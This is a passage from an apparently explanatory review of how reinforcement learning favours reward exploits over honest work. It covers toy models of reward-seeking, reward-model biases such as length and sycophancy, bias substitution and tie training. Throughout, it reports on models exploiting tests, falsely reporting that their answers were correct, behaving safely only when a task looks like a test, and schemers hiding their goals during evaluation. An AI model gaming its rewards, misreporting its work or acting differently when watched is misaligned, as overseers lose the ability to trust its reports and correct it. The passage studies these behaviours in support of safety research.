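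Each round multiplies the odds of the exploit by 5, the ratio of its success rate (1) to that of honest work (0.2). The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 5 to 99, 25 to 99, 125 to 99 and 625 to 99. The second column of the table gives these odds as shares. In the last two columns, the policy gets better at honest work as it trains.

| Round | Exploit's share, honest success fixed at 20% | Honest success, if it improves | Exploit's share, if honest success improves |
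|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | – | 1% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 50% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 80% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 95% | 11.7% |

As the honest strategy succeeds more often, the multiplier falls from 5 to 2, then to 1.25 and 1.05. The honest strategy's learnability is how quickly its success rate rises. Once it always succeeds, the multiplier is 1, so the exploit's share stops growing, but the exploit doesn't disappear. Reducing its share would require a reward that the exploit sometimes fails to earn.

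If the exploit starts at 1 attempt in 10,000, it passes 50% of attempts after six rounds instead of three. But with 1,000 attempts per round, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first round, and honest work may improve a great deal before the exploit first appears.

Many training algorithms also favour rare strategies less than this example does. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the log-odds of a strategy rise in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*)*g*, where *p* is its share of attempts and *g* is its lead in success rate. With the same lead, they rise about 25 times more slowly at a share of 1% than at 50%. The time a rare strategy needs to take over is roughly inversely proportional to its starting share. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such patterns "rich-get-richer".

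### Which exploit comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether starting rates predict which exploit a policy learns. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content, and the researchers identified 14 kinds of these empty answers. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They called the product of these two rates that kind's exposure.

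The original policy produced an empty answer in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers raised the rates by fine-tuning it on data that included some empty answers. They then did 36 training runs with seven judges, and at least one kind of empty answer took hold in 12 of them. The first kind to take hold always had the highest exposure in its run, but it had the judge's highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest starting rate in two. The number of steps before it took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, much as the policy-gradient calculation predicts for a rare strategy.

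In six further runs, the researchers added only two kinds of empty answer, one more common and the other more acceptable to the judge. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six. The direct test of whether a higher starting rate makes exploitation more likely was less conclusive (p = 0.056). Three runs without added empty answers showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and never on problems it had solved five to seven times. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces rewarded attempts more strongly when they are rare. By its formula, a single success gets a weight of about 2.5, while each of six successes gets about 0.5. The algorithm therefore reinforces an accepted empty answer more strongly on a problem the policy can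 rarely solve.

A judge's overall accuracy did not reliably predict whether a policy would exploit it. Policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted certain empty answers far more often, and testing it on ordinary answers had not revealed this.

Exposure predicted only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a kind of empty answer that the judge accepted more often. The selection example also suggests that a strategy's starting rate matters most early on, and that its relative success matters more once the policy has tried the alternatives often enough.

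Other experiments also found large differences in how quickly policies learn exploits. The 2026 paper *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that exploitation of different biases planted in graders began at very different times and grew at different speeds. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, policies learned to exploit coding tests very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits.

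Reinforcement learning can also change which existing behaviour a model uses without teaching it a new one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers first fine-tuned models to behave like a mixture of two policies. One policy answered questions well when they carried the first of two formatting tags and badly when they carried the second, and the other policy did the opposite. They then trained the mixture by reinforcement learning on questions with only one of the tags. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose from 46% to 92% with that tag and fell from 44% to 0% on the same questions with the other tag. Because the researchers built the mixture deliberately, the result shows that such selection can happen but not how often it does.

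### A toy model of reward-seeking

An exploit may work on only one kind of task. A more general strategy is to reason about how the grader will score each new task. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, presents a toy model of when this strategy becomes dominant. The post defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting to achieve reward and acts accordingly across a set of environments (tasks together with their scoring methods).

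In the toy model, the average reward in one environment is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*l*.

Here *p* is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, *s* is the average reward on those attempts, and *l* is the average reward on the rest. The post calls *l* the local skill because it may be useful only in that environment. The skill gap is *s* − *l*. The two skills and the tendency to seek reward each have their own learnability. Each can also transfer, meaning that training in one environment changes it in others.

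With a single environment, this is much like the selection example. Reward-seeking starts out rare but more successful, and it may lose its lead as local skill improves. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skill hardly transfers, more environments help reward-seeking, because its growth in one environment then also depends on training in all the others, while each local skill still has to improve separately. The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training.

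A rough calculation shows why a rarer tendency needs more environments. Let *g* be the skill gap and *K* the learnability of the tendency to seek reward, including transfer. While *p* is small, *p* grows at a rate of about *Kp*²*g* under the policy-gradient rule above, so 1/*p* falls at a rate of about *Kg*. If the gap averages 0.5 for 10 units of time before local skill closes it, 1/*p* falls by about 5*K* in that time.

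If *p* starts at 1%, then 1/*p* starts at 100, and reward-seeking takes over if *K* is about 20 or more. If *p* starts at 0.1%, *K* has to be about 200 or more. If the first environment contributes 1 to *K* and each additional one contributes 0.5, the critical diversity is about 39 environments in the first case and 399 in the second. So when reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it needs about ten times as many environments to take over. *Physics of RL* similarly reports a nearly straight boundary between the two outcomes on a plot with logarithmic scales.

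The post also simulates environments that differ in their starting rates, skills and learnability, with more transfer between similar ones. The pattern persists if reward-seeking is more successful on average and transfers at least as well as local skill, and it depends mainly on those two conditions. The absolute numbers of environments mean little, because the simulations rescale the distances between environments to give comparable results.

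The toy model makes several strong assumptions. It treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, describes the tendency to seek reward with one number per environment, adds up transfer linearly, and has the two skills develop separately. In practice, reasoning about a grader may work only if the model being trained can also do much of the task. The post suggests that reward-seeking would win more easily if it could draw on local skill in this way.

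One reader objected that the model ignores how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking replaces many separate skills, it could reduce how much the network has to learn and become dominant from almost any starting rate. If it depends on those skills anyway, it is one more thing to learn and might not develop. The same reader pointed out that transfer alone doesn't identify reward-seeking, because arithmetic also transfers well. Another asked whether the model distinguishes a policy that plans to get reward from one that past rewards have merely shaped. The post's author replied that what matters is whether the policy reasons about the grading process, in any form.

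### Selection and its critics

The toy model is a mathematical version of the behavioral selection model, a broader idea from 2025. It treats a trained model's behaviour as the result of many internal patterns of computation, each influencing it in certain contexts. Training strengthens a pattern if the actions it produces lead to reward. A pattern or combination of patterns is maximally fit if no alternative would gain more influence through training.

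At least three kinds of motivation could be maximally fit. A reward-seeker pursues reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A schemer has some other long-term goal and earns reward to keep its influence after training. The third possibility is a patchwork of narrower tendencies, such as one for passing tests and another for scoring well with a reward model. Models with these different motivations can behave identically in training but very differently afterwards.

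The intended motivation is maximally fit only if no other motivation ever earns more reward. Suppose 10 of every 100 coding tasks have a faulty test that rejects correct work. A policy that always follows the task description earns 90 rewards, while one that always satisfies the tests earns 100. In the selection example, the odds of the second policy would then grow by 11% each round, and it would go from 1% of attempts to half in 44 rounds. With one faulty task in 100, this would take about 457 rounds. Even a small flaw could therefore matter in a long enough training run, provided the policy sometimes tries the behaviour that earns more reward.

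The behavioral selection model bases its predictions on a motivation's fitness and on a prior, which covers everything else that makes one motivation more likely than another. Pretraining may make the intended motivation common before reinforcement learning begins, and many policies finish training without trying an exploit that would have earned reward. A bias toward simplicity may favour one general motivation over a large patchwork, while pressure for speed may favour narrow habits that need less reasoning. Some people argue that schemers are likely because many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. A critic replied that counting goals proves nothing without evidence about which of them neural networks tend to learn.

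Developers also select models by testing them before release. If a test offers reward for clearly harmful behaviour, a simple reward-seeker may reveal itself, but a schemer has a reason to behave well. Testing could therefore remove some unwanted motivations and favour others that are harder to detect. The order in which a policy learns things also plays little part in the model, though an early penalty might stop a policy from ever trying a later, higher-reward version of the same exploit.

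*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that we shouldn't expect trained policies to aim at reward. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Its main point is that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations it used to recognise the rubbish and move it. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot already has them and they contribute to its actions.

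Turner also replies to the argument that training selects for high reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people do not simply try to maximise it. An agent that already cares about clearing rubbish might avoid controlling its own reward, since doing so could change what it cares about. Mathematical guarantees that a policy will find the highest reward require far more exploration than real training allows, so they don't settle the question.

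This reply is weaker when the reward is faulty, because a policy that pursues reward can then earn more of it than one that does the task. But the behaviour that training favours might still be a narrow habit, such as satisfying one kind of faulty test, so faulty reward doesn't establish that the policy aims at reward in general. An early commenter on the essay raised a related doubt, pointing out that developers normally use gradient descent specifically to find policies that earn a lot of reward.

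The essay's argument covers policy-gradient training, but Turner had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about graders and rewards, so it may reason about them from the beginning. OpenAI observed elaborate reasoning of this kind by the end of capabilities-focused training. A comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes an earlier OpenAI finding that this reasoning increased during part of o3's training, before any safety training. In some cases, a model correctly recognised a safety test but wrongly concluded that it should follow dangerous instructions.

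### Policies trained on exploitable tasks

In a 2026 experiment, researchers used only reinforcement learning to train two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with exploitable tests. They gave the models no documents describing the exploits beforehand. Both models learned to exploit the tests reliably, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Many exploits required attention to the particular task, so memorising one trick was not always enough.

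After training, the models also exploited new tasks more often than before, especially when the task resembled their training or the scoring was obvious. On less familiar tasks, they often tried one exploit and stopped when it failed, or didn't look for one. Unlike the models in an earlier Anthropic study of reward hacking, they showed almost no broader misbehaviour, scoring near zero on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage.

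The researchers concluded that the models had learned a collection of exploits and a mild preference for using them. This fits the idea of a patchwork better than the idea of a general reward-seeker. But it is only weak evidence against the diversity hypothesis of *Physics of RL*, because nearly all the tasks involved software and the researchers did not compare different levels of diversity. They also thought their training might have been too short or poorly tuned. They could have tested directly for reward-seeking by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

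Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked what a policy could do before it began to exploit its reward. They trained models on programming-contest problems, using a test system with three known loopholes, and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. They used a fuller set of tests, which didn't affect the reward, to check whether the program was correct. They counted an attempt as an exploit if it scored at least 80% on the reward tests and almost nothing on the fuller set.

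At regular intervals, the researchers gave the policy fixed programs and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. The main 14-billion-parameter model first showed a clear ability to judge correctness at around step 27, to predict the test result at step 47, and to describe exploits at step 103. Sustained exploitation, defined as at least 25% of attempts, began only at step 164. Checkpoints that exploited the tests on fewer than 5% of attempts but scored high on all three questions averaged 37% exploitation twenty steps later.

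Exploitation also increased sharply with model size, although this pattern depends on only a few models.

| Parameters | Attempts that exploited the tests after training |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% |
| 7 billion | 48% |
| 14 billion | 65% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as threshold-like. The smallest model also had a low combined score on the three questions, so it may not have understood the tests well enough to exploit them. But another 1.5-billion-parameter model, used by Lyu and colleagues, learned to exploit its judge once they had raised its starting rate. The exploits in that study were much simpler, so the two results don't conflict. Together they suggest that larger models may exploit rewards more because they are more likely to find a working exploit.

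The policy's behaviour closely followed changes to the reward during training. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, between 85% and 91% of the remaining exploits used the third. When they switched to a correct reward at step 180, exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's answers to the three questions hardly changed. After 80 steps with the correct reward, the researchers restored the faulty one, and sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

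The strategy could have returned this quickly without a hidden general drive to seek reward, because the correct reward had made it rare but hadn't eliminated it. The policy still exploited the tests on 3% of attempts, and it probably began the second round of training with more practice and a higher starting rate than the original model.

IBM Research describes a more direct choice between two cues in *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026). In one of four games, models received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. They learned to behave safely when the style was associated with tests and unsafely when it was associated with ordinary use, so style determined their behaviour more than whether the request was harmful. Another game rewarded models for reporting that their own answers were correct. When audits were rare, the models learned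 to report success whether or not their answers were correct.

In both of these games, the models first found the rewarded behaviour by chance, and training then made it more common. In a third game, summaries were rewarded for how much their wording overlapped with a reference text. The artifact earned reward from the start, so the models did not need to discover a rare exploit. IBM Research also found that learning one exploit could help a model find others, and that fine-tuning a second model on the first one's outputs could pass the behaviour on. That is more transfer than in the experiment with Kimi and GPT-OSS, though IBM's tasks were simpler and its published summary gives few numbers.

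### Released models and harder tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 finished models exploit tasks they could also do honestly, such as processing data and searching logs. Each task had several steps and natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a check or taking answers from a file meant for the grader. Overall exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

The closest comparison was between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised examples, exploited 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, exploited 13.9%. The difference appeared in all four families of tasks. This is good evidence that the later training mattered, but, as Thaman also notes, it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differed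 in their whole later training.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra complications, but left the opportunities to cheat unchanged. Successful honest attempts took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and exploit rates rose for every model.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
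| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Lyu and colleagues similarly found that their policy learned exploits only on hard problems, but their result concerns training. A hard task gives an exploit a larger relative advantage, so training reinforces it more. Thaman's benchmark tests models after training, when harder tasks change which of its existing strategies a model uses. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too small to be statistically significant by itself.

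Restricting access to files, checking each step and protecting the scoring system reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The task success rate barely changed, falling from 83.2% to 82.8%. Using the same measures during training might stop a policy from earning the rewards that make an exploit common, though the benchmark did not test this.

### Rewarding good behaviour

Reinforcement learning can also select for the intended behaviour if the reward favours it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations about difficult situations, in which they rewarded 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computing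 power.

The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and helpfulness, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The subjects included deception, medical advice and exploitation of coding tests.

In a stricter test of transfer, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, its score for avoiding exploits rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations. In the toy model's terms, the good behaviour transferred well between environments, as *Physics of RL* assumes reward-seeking does.

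The improvement depended on which responses earned reward, not just on the difficult situations in the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the beneficial traits, results improved on seven of ten representative evaluations. When they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, none of the ten improved significantly.

Some of the change came from the trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. In ordinary conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

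These results fit the selection example, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more reward than the alternatives. They don't show which motivation the training produced, because a model that tries to satisfy graders would also learn to be truthful when graders reward truthfulness. Some evaluations used prompts from real users, and the model improved on 14 of 16 of these, so it probably wasn't just recognising artificial tests. The method depends on graders who can tell truthful answers from ones that only sound truthful.

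## What reward models learn from human preferences

To fit a reward model, developers have people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and learns to predict these choices. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for relating scores to choices, gives the probability that a person prefers answer B to answer A as

*P*(B preferred to A) = *e*^(*r*(B)) / (*e*^(*r*(A)) + *e*^(*r*(B))).

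If B scores one point more than A, the predicted probability that a person chooses B is 73%. If B scores three points more, the probability is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. As with the feature strengths, only the difference between the scores matters.

This is the cross-entropy loss that classifiers use, with the difference in scores as the margin. A reward model is in effect a classifier of pairs, so much of the evidence about classifiers should apply to it. In the feature-strength study, for instance, a reward model tended to learn the style features that classifiers had favored over competing ones.

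The policy then trains on the reward model's scores, and it too can learn either cue. Suppose a reward model adds one point for each point of quality and 0.2 points for every 100 words. If the answers people compared typically differ by two points of quality and 50 words, length contributes only 0.1 points to the difference in score, and the reward model nearly always picks the better answer. But a policy that could either improve its quality by one point or write 1,000 more words would gain twice as much from the extra words. A small error in the reward model can therefore lead the policy to learn length instead of quality. Even with a perfect reward model, a policy can learn the wrong cue if its training tasks are too uniform, as the CoinRun agents did.

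### Accurate reward models and poor policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied both stages in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which they used to label 52,326 pairs of attempts. They trained a small network on these labels, then trained a policy on the network's scores. For comparison, they trained another policy directly on the true reward.

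| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Policy's success, learned reward | Policy's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models scored the poor policies higher than the good ones, which shows that the reinforcement learning worked. In Feeding, the poor policies scored 277 on average and the good ones 124. The reward model had learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. Nearly all the training attempts approached from the front, where a smaller signed distance also means a closer spoon. The policy learned to reduce the signed distance further by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

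All the labels in this experiment were correct. The reward model still went wrong because its training examples were too uniform to separate the two rules, so the policy had to learn from a faulty reward.

Tien and colleagues also varied the conditions to see what made the problem worse:

- **Distractor features.** In Reacher, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the size of the movements, but the reward model could also see the arm's joint angles and speeds. In the training data, speed was slightly correlated with reward, so the policy learned to spin the arm very fast. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. In Feeding, removing them didn't help, because the misleading cue was a distance that the reward model needed.
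- **Noisy preferences.** The researchers simulated people who sometimes chose the worse attempt, gave less weight to its early part, or skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad. Policies became much worse, while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. For an ideal learner, random errors leave the order of the cues unchanged, so this result suggests that noise affects how a network generalises beyond its data.
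- **Partial observability.** When the reward model in Feeding could not see the food, the policy's success rate was 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when it could. The policy carried the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information mattered only to the reward model.
- **Model capacity.** Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies, even after careful tuning.

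Training on the itch-scratching task failed even with more data, a larger reward model, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch. The reward model's other inputs already contained the information needed to infer success, so the new input only made the intended feature more available.

The experiments used small networks and simulated preferences, but they show that a reward model can pass a held-out test and still be a poor guide for training, because training pushes the policy toward cases unlike those in the test. A penalty for leaving the training data did not fix this. The policy learned to exploit the penalty too, and its performance got worse.

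### Length and sycophancy

The best-known artifact in language reward models is a preference for length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) documented that reward models often favour longer answers even when these are no more helpful. Another artifact is a preference for sycophancy, or agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. People who compare answers may like both length and agreement.

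Preference training can also strengthen the intended features. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (*SEAL*, 2025) examined an older open reward model before and after training on 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model labelled the answers for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how many points each feature added to an answer's score. The estimated effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09 points, while that of eloquence fell from +1.40 to +0.81.

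The trained reward model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs, including 8% that it had ranked correctly before. Some of these disagreements may be due to incorrect labels. The language model agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone also made disagreement more likely, so tone influenced the scores too.

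Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found statistically significant sycophancy in all five reward models they tested, though the four newer ones were much less sycophantic than the oldest. They class sycophancy among the biases that are hard to fix with simple linear corrections, because a reward model's internal signal for a good answer overlaps with its signal for agreement.

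Length also still affects reward models' scores. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between score and length for five reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and found an average size of 0.316. A published correction reduced this to 0.037, but that figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas a policy has to choose between answers to the same prompt. When answers to the same prompt were compared after the correction, the four newest models favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On a set of maths problems, the same correction left all five models favouring longer answers, the four newest more strongly than before.

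### When one bias replaces another

Even a correction that works can move the problem elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the scores of a recent open reward model. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting four times, then tested the trained models on multiple-choice questions and on open trivia questions, for which the models also had to state their confidence.

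| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But on open questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points without a penalty to 43 with the larger penalty. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible.

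Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because correcting for one bias leads the policy to exploit another. They suggest that expressing doubt takes words and reward models tend to reward confidence, so a policy trained to be brief drops its hedges. This is plausible, but most of the wider gap came from lower accuracy, and stated confidence rose by only four points. The accuracy figure for the larger penalty is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the penalty did hidden damage than it does for how the damage happened.

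A length penalty could in principle encourage sycophancy too. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But in the training experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave up an answer when a user questioned it.

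### Why a fixed audit set is not enough

Developers usually check a correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers that the reward model scores before and after. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always show whether the correction removed a bias or replaced it with another. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

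The proof relies on the result of training depending on the starting policy as well as the reward model. Training normally penalizes moving too far from the starting policy, so features that tend to occur together in that policy's answers also tend to change together. The audit set contains no information about which features these are. Several starting policies can therefore be consistent with the same reward model, correction and audit set, yet lead to very different results after training.

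A simplified version has three features: quality, confidence and length. The original reward model gives one point for each unit of each feature, and the correction removes the points for length. If the features are normally distributed and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a strength of 1, the correction changes average quality and average confidence by minus each feature's covariance with length among the starting policy's answers. In the table, these covariances are −0.2, 0.2 or 0, depending on the starting policy.

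| In the starting policy, longer answers tend to be | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | +0.2 | 0 | The correction works |
| Worse, and less confident | +0.2 | +0.2 | Quality improves, but another bias grows |
| Better, and less confident | −0.2 | +0.2 | Another bias replaces length |
| Better, and equally confident | −0.2 | 0 | The correction goes too far |

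Every audit score is the same in all four rows, so no calculation based on those scores can distinguish the rows. Adding more answers or more kinds of bias to the audit set would not help.

The proof shows only that audit scores can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment on ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark predicted the quality of the resulting policies fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the policy generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, and 0.61 when the policy was trained by reinforcement learning.

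Evaluating the policy's own outputs solves the problem because it measures what the two middle columns of the table show. Developers can train briefly on the old reward and on the corrected one, then compare answer quality and the level of each unwanted feature. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more starting policies. They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores, because halving every score leaves the rankings the same but affects the policy as much as doubling the penalty for moving away from its starting point.

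This evaluation needs a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers lack when graders are easy to fool, and it can rule out substitution only among the features they thought to measure. In a survey of 30 published methods for correcting bias, Lamparth and colleagues found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. Twelve of the methods improved the quality of a policy's outputs, but their developers did not report what happened to other biases.

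### Training on ties

Correcting biases one at a time is risky if each correction can strengthen another bias. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose tie training, which tries to weaken many biases at once. It adds training pairs whose answers are equally good but differ in irrelevant features, and picks the "winner" of each pair at random.

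Suppose one answer in a tied pair is longer, and the model scores it two points higher. If the random label favours the longer answer, the learning signal is only 0.12, because the model already gave that result a high probability. If the label favours the shorter answer, the signal is 0.88 in the other direction. On average, training therefore reduces the difference in scores to zero. Since the answers are equally good, that difference can only come from irrelevant features, so those features lose weight. Developers don't need to know which features are irrelevant, as long as the answers in some tied pairs differ in them.

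Moya and colleagues calculated the effect for a model that adds up weighted features, assuming that differences in scores stay small. If irrelevant features vary equally in every direction, training on ties multiplies their total weight by at most

*α*/(*α* + (1 − *α*)*k*).

Here *α* is the share of ordinary pairs, and *k* is how much more the irrelevant features vary in the ties than in the ordinary pairs. With *k* = 5, the weight falls to 64% of its original value when 10% of the data are ties, and to 32% when 30% are.

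They also argue that ordinary preference training generally gives some weight to irrelevant features, such as length, however much data there is, because preferred answers may be longer on average and differences in length may go along with differences in quality. But these two effects can cancel. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with scores that depend only on quality, and the model can measure quality perfectly, then the best-fitting weight on length is zero. Lasting reliance on length needs a further cause, such as systematic errors in the choices or a kind of quality that is hard for the model to extract, both of which are common in practice.

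The main experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the policy itself. The model had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating affected which was better, while features such as street number and lobby size did not. In training, the irrelevant features correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's true value. The researchers then tested the model with this correlation intact, removed and reversed.

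| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties, large irrelevant differences | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant features still following value | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

Extra data alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the two kinds of tie had different effects. In a separate test on a small neural network, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% when the number of ordinary pairs increased from 2,000 to 128,000. When a quarter of the data were ties, accuracy rose to about 70%, but only once the dataset was fairly large.

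A tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score, so Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026, *Selective Tie Learning*) selected the ties with the largest difference in scores. With 500 ties, this raised accuracy on a reversed hotel test to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. In a second task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in the test, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers had built these ties to be equal, but in real data a large difference in scores might mean that one answer is better, so the same method could select pairs that were wrongly labelled as ties.

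*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) replaces the random labels with ones that always favour the answer without the unwanted style. It weights these labels to cancel the average difference in style between preferred and rejected answers. This removes the average bias at the start of training, but not the correlation between style and content. The method also requires developers to know which style they want to discourage.

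The most serious difficulty is deciding which answers are equally good. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method, asked how it would help when a fallible judge can see only whether an answer looks good. The post's author replied that ties chosen by a more careful judge can make the model rely less on what impresses a hasty judge, but can't make the model better than the careful judge's standard. A judge who misses a fault could even make the model worse, because if two answers look equally good but only one is correct, labeling one as better at random teaches the model to be indifferent to correctness.

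Moya and colleagues say that finding reliable ties on a large scale is an open problem. Their language-model experiments used invented data and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. Such a policy could still find and exploit an irrelevant feature that did not vary in any of the ties.

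## Whether instructions during training change the cue learned

A pretrained language model can follow instructions, so when the training examples fit two cues equally well, a sentence in the training prompt can indicate which one to learn. Developers have tried naming the feature they want the model to learn and, conversely, requesting the behaviour they don't want.

### Naming the intended feature

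The feature-strength study tested prompts that named one of the two competing features. For example, to make a classifier sort passages by how many exact figures they contain, the researcher described that property in the prompt and told the model to ignore all others. The researcher named each feature in turn for all 663 pairs and compared the results with those from a neutral prompt of the same form.

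Naming a feature in the instructions made the fine-tuned classifier rely on it more in the large majority of cases. This was usually true even when the classifier had favoured the other feature, although the shift was not always large enough to reverse that preference. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when they were named, probably because it already relied on them about as much as it could. Lying was harder to teach this way, and naming it worked well only in the 27-billion-parameter model.

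The linear probe results barely changed, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The researcher concluded that naming a feature changes the model's answer but not its representation of the passage.

In these contests, the labels fitted both features equally well. It is harder for an instruction to change what a model learns if the reward favours the artifact. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models by reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. The test software had three known weaknesses, one of which let a program end the tests early and report success. All five versions of the system prompt described these weaknesses, but their instructions ranged from requesting their use to prohibiting it.

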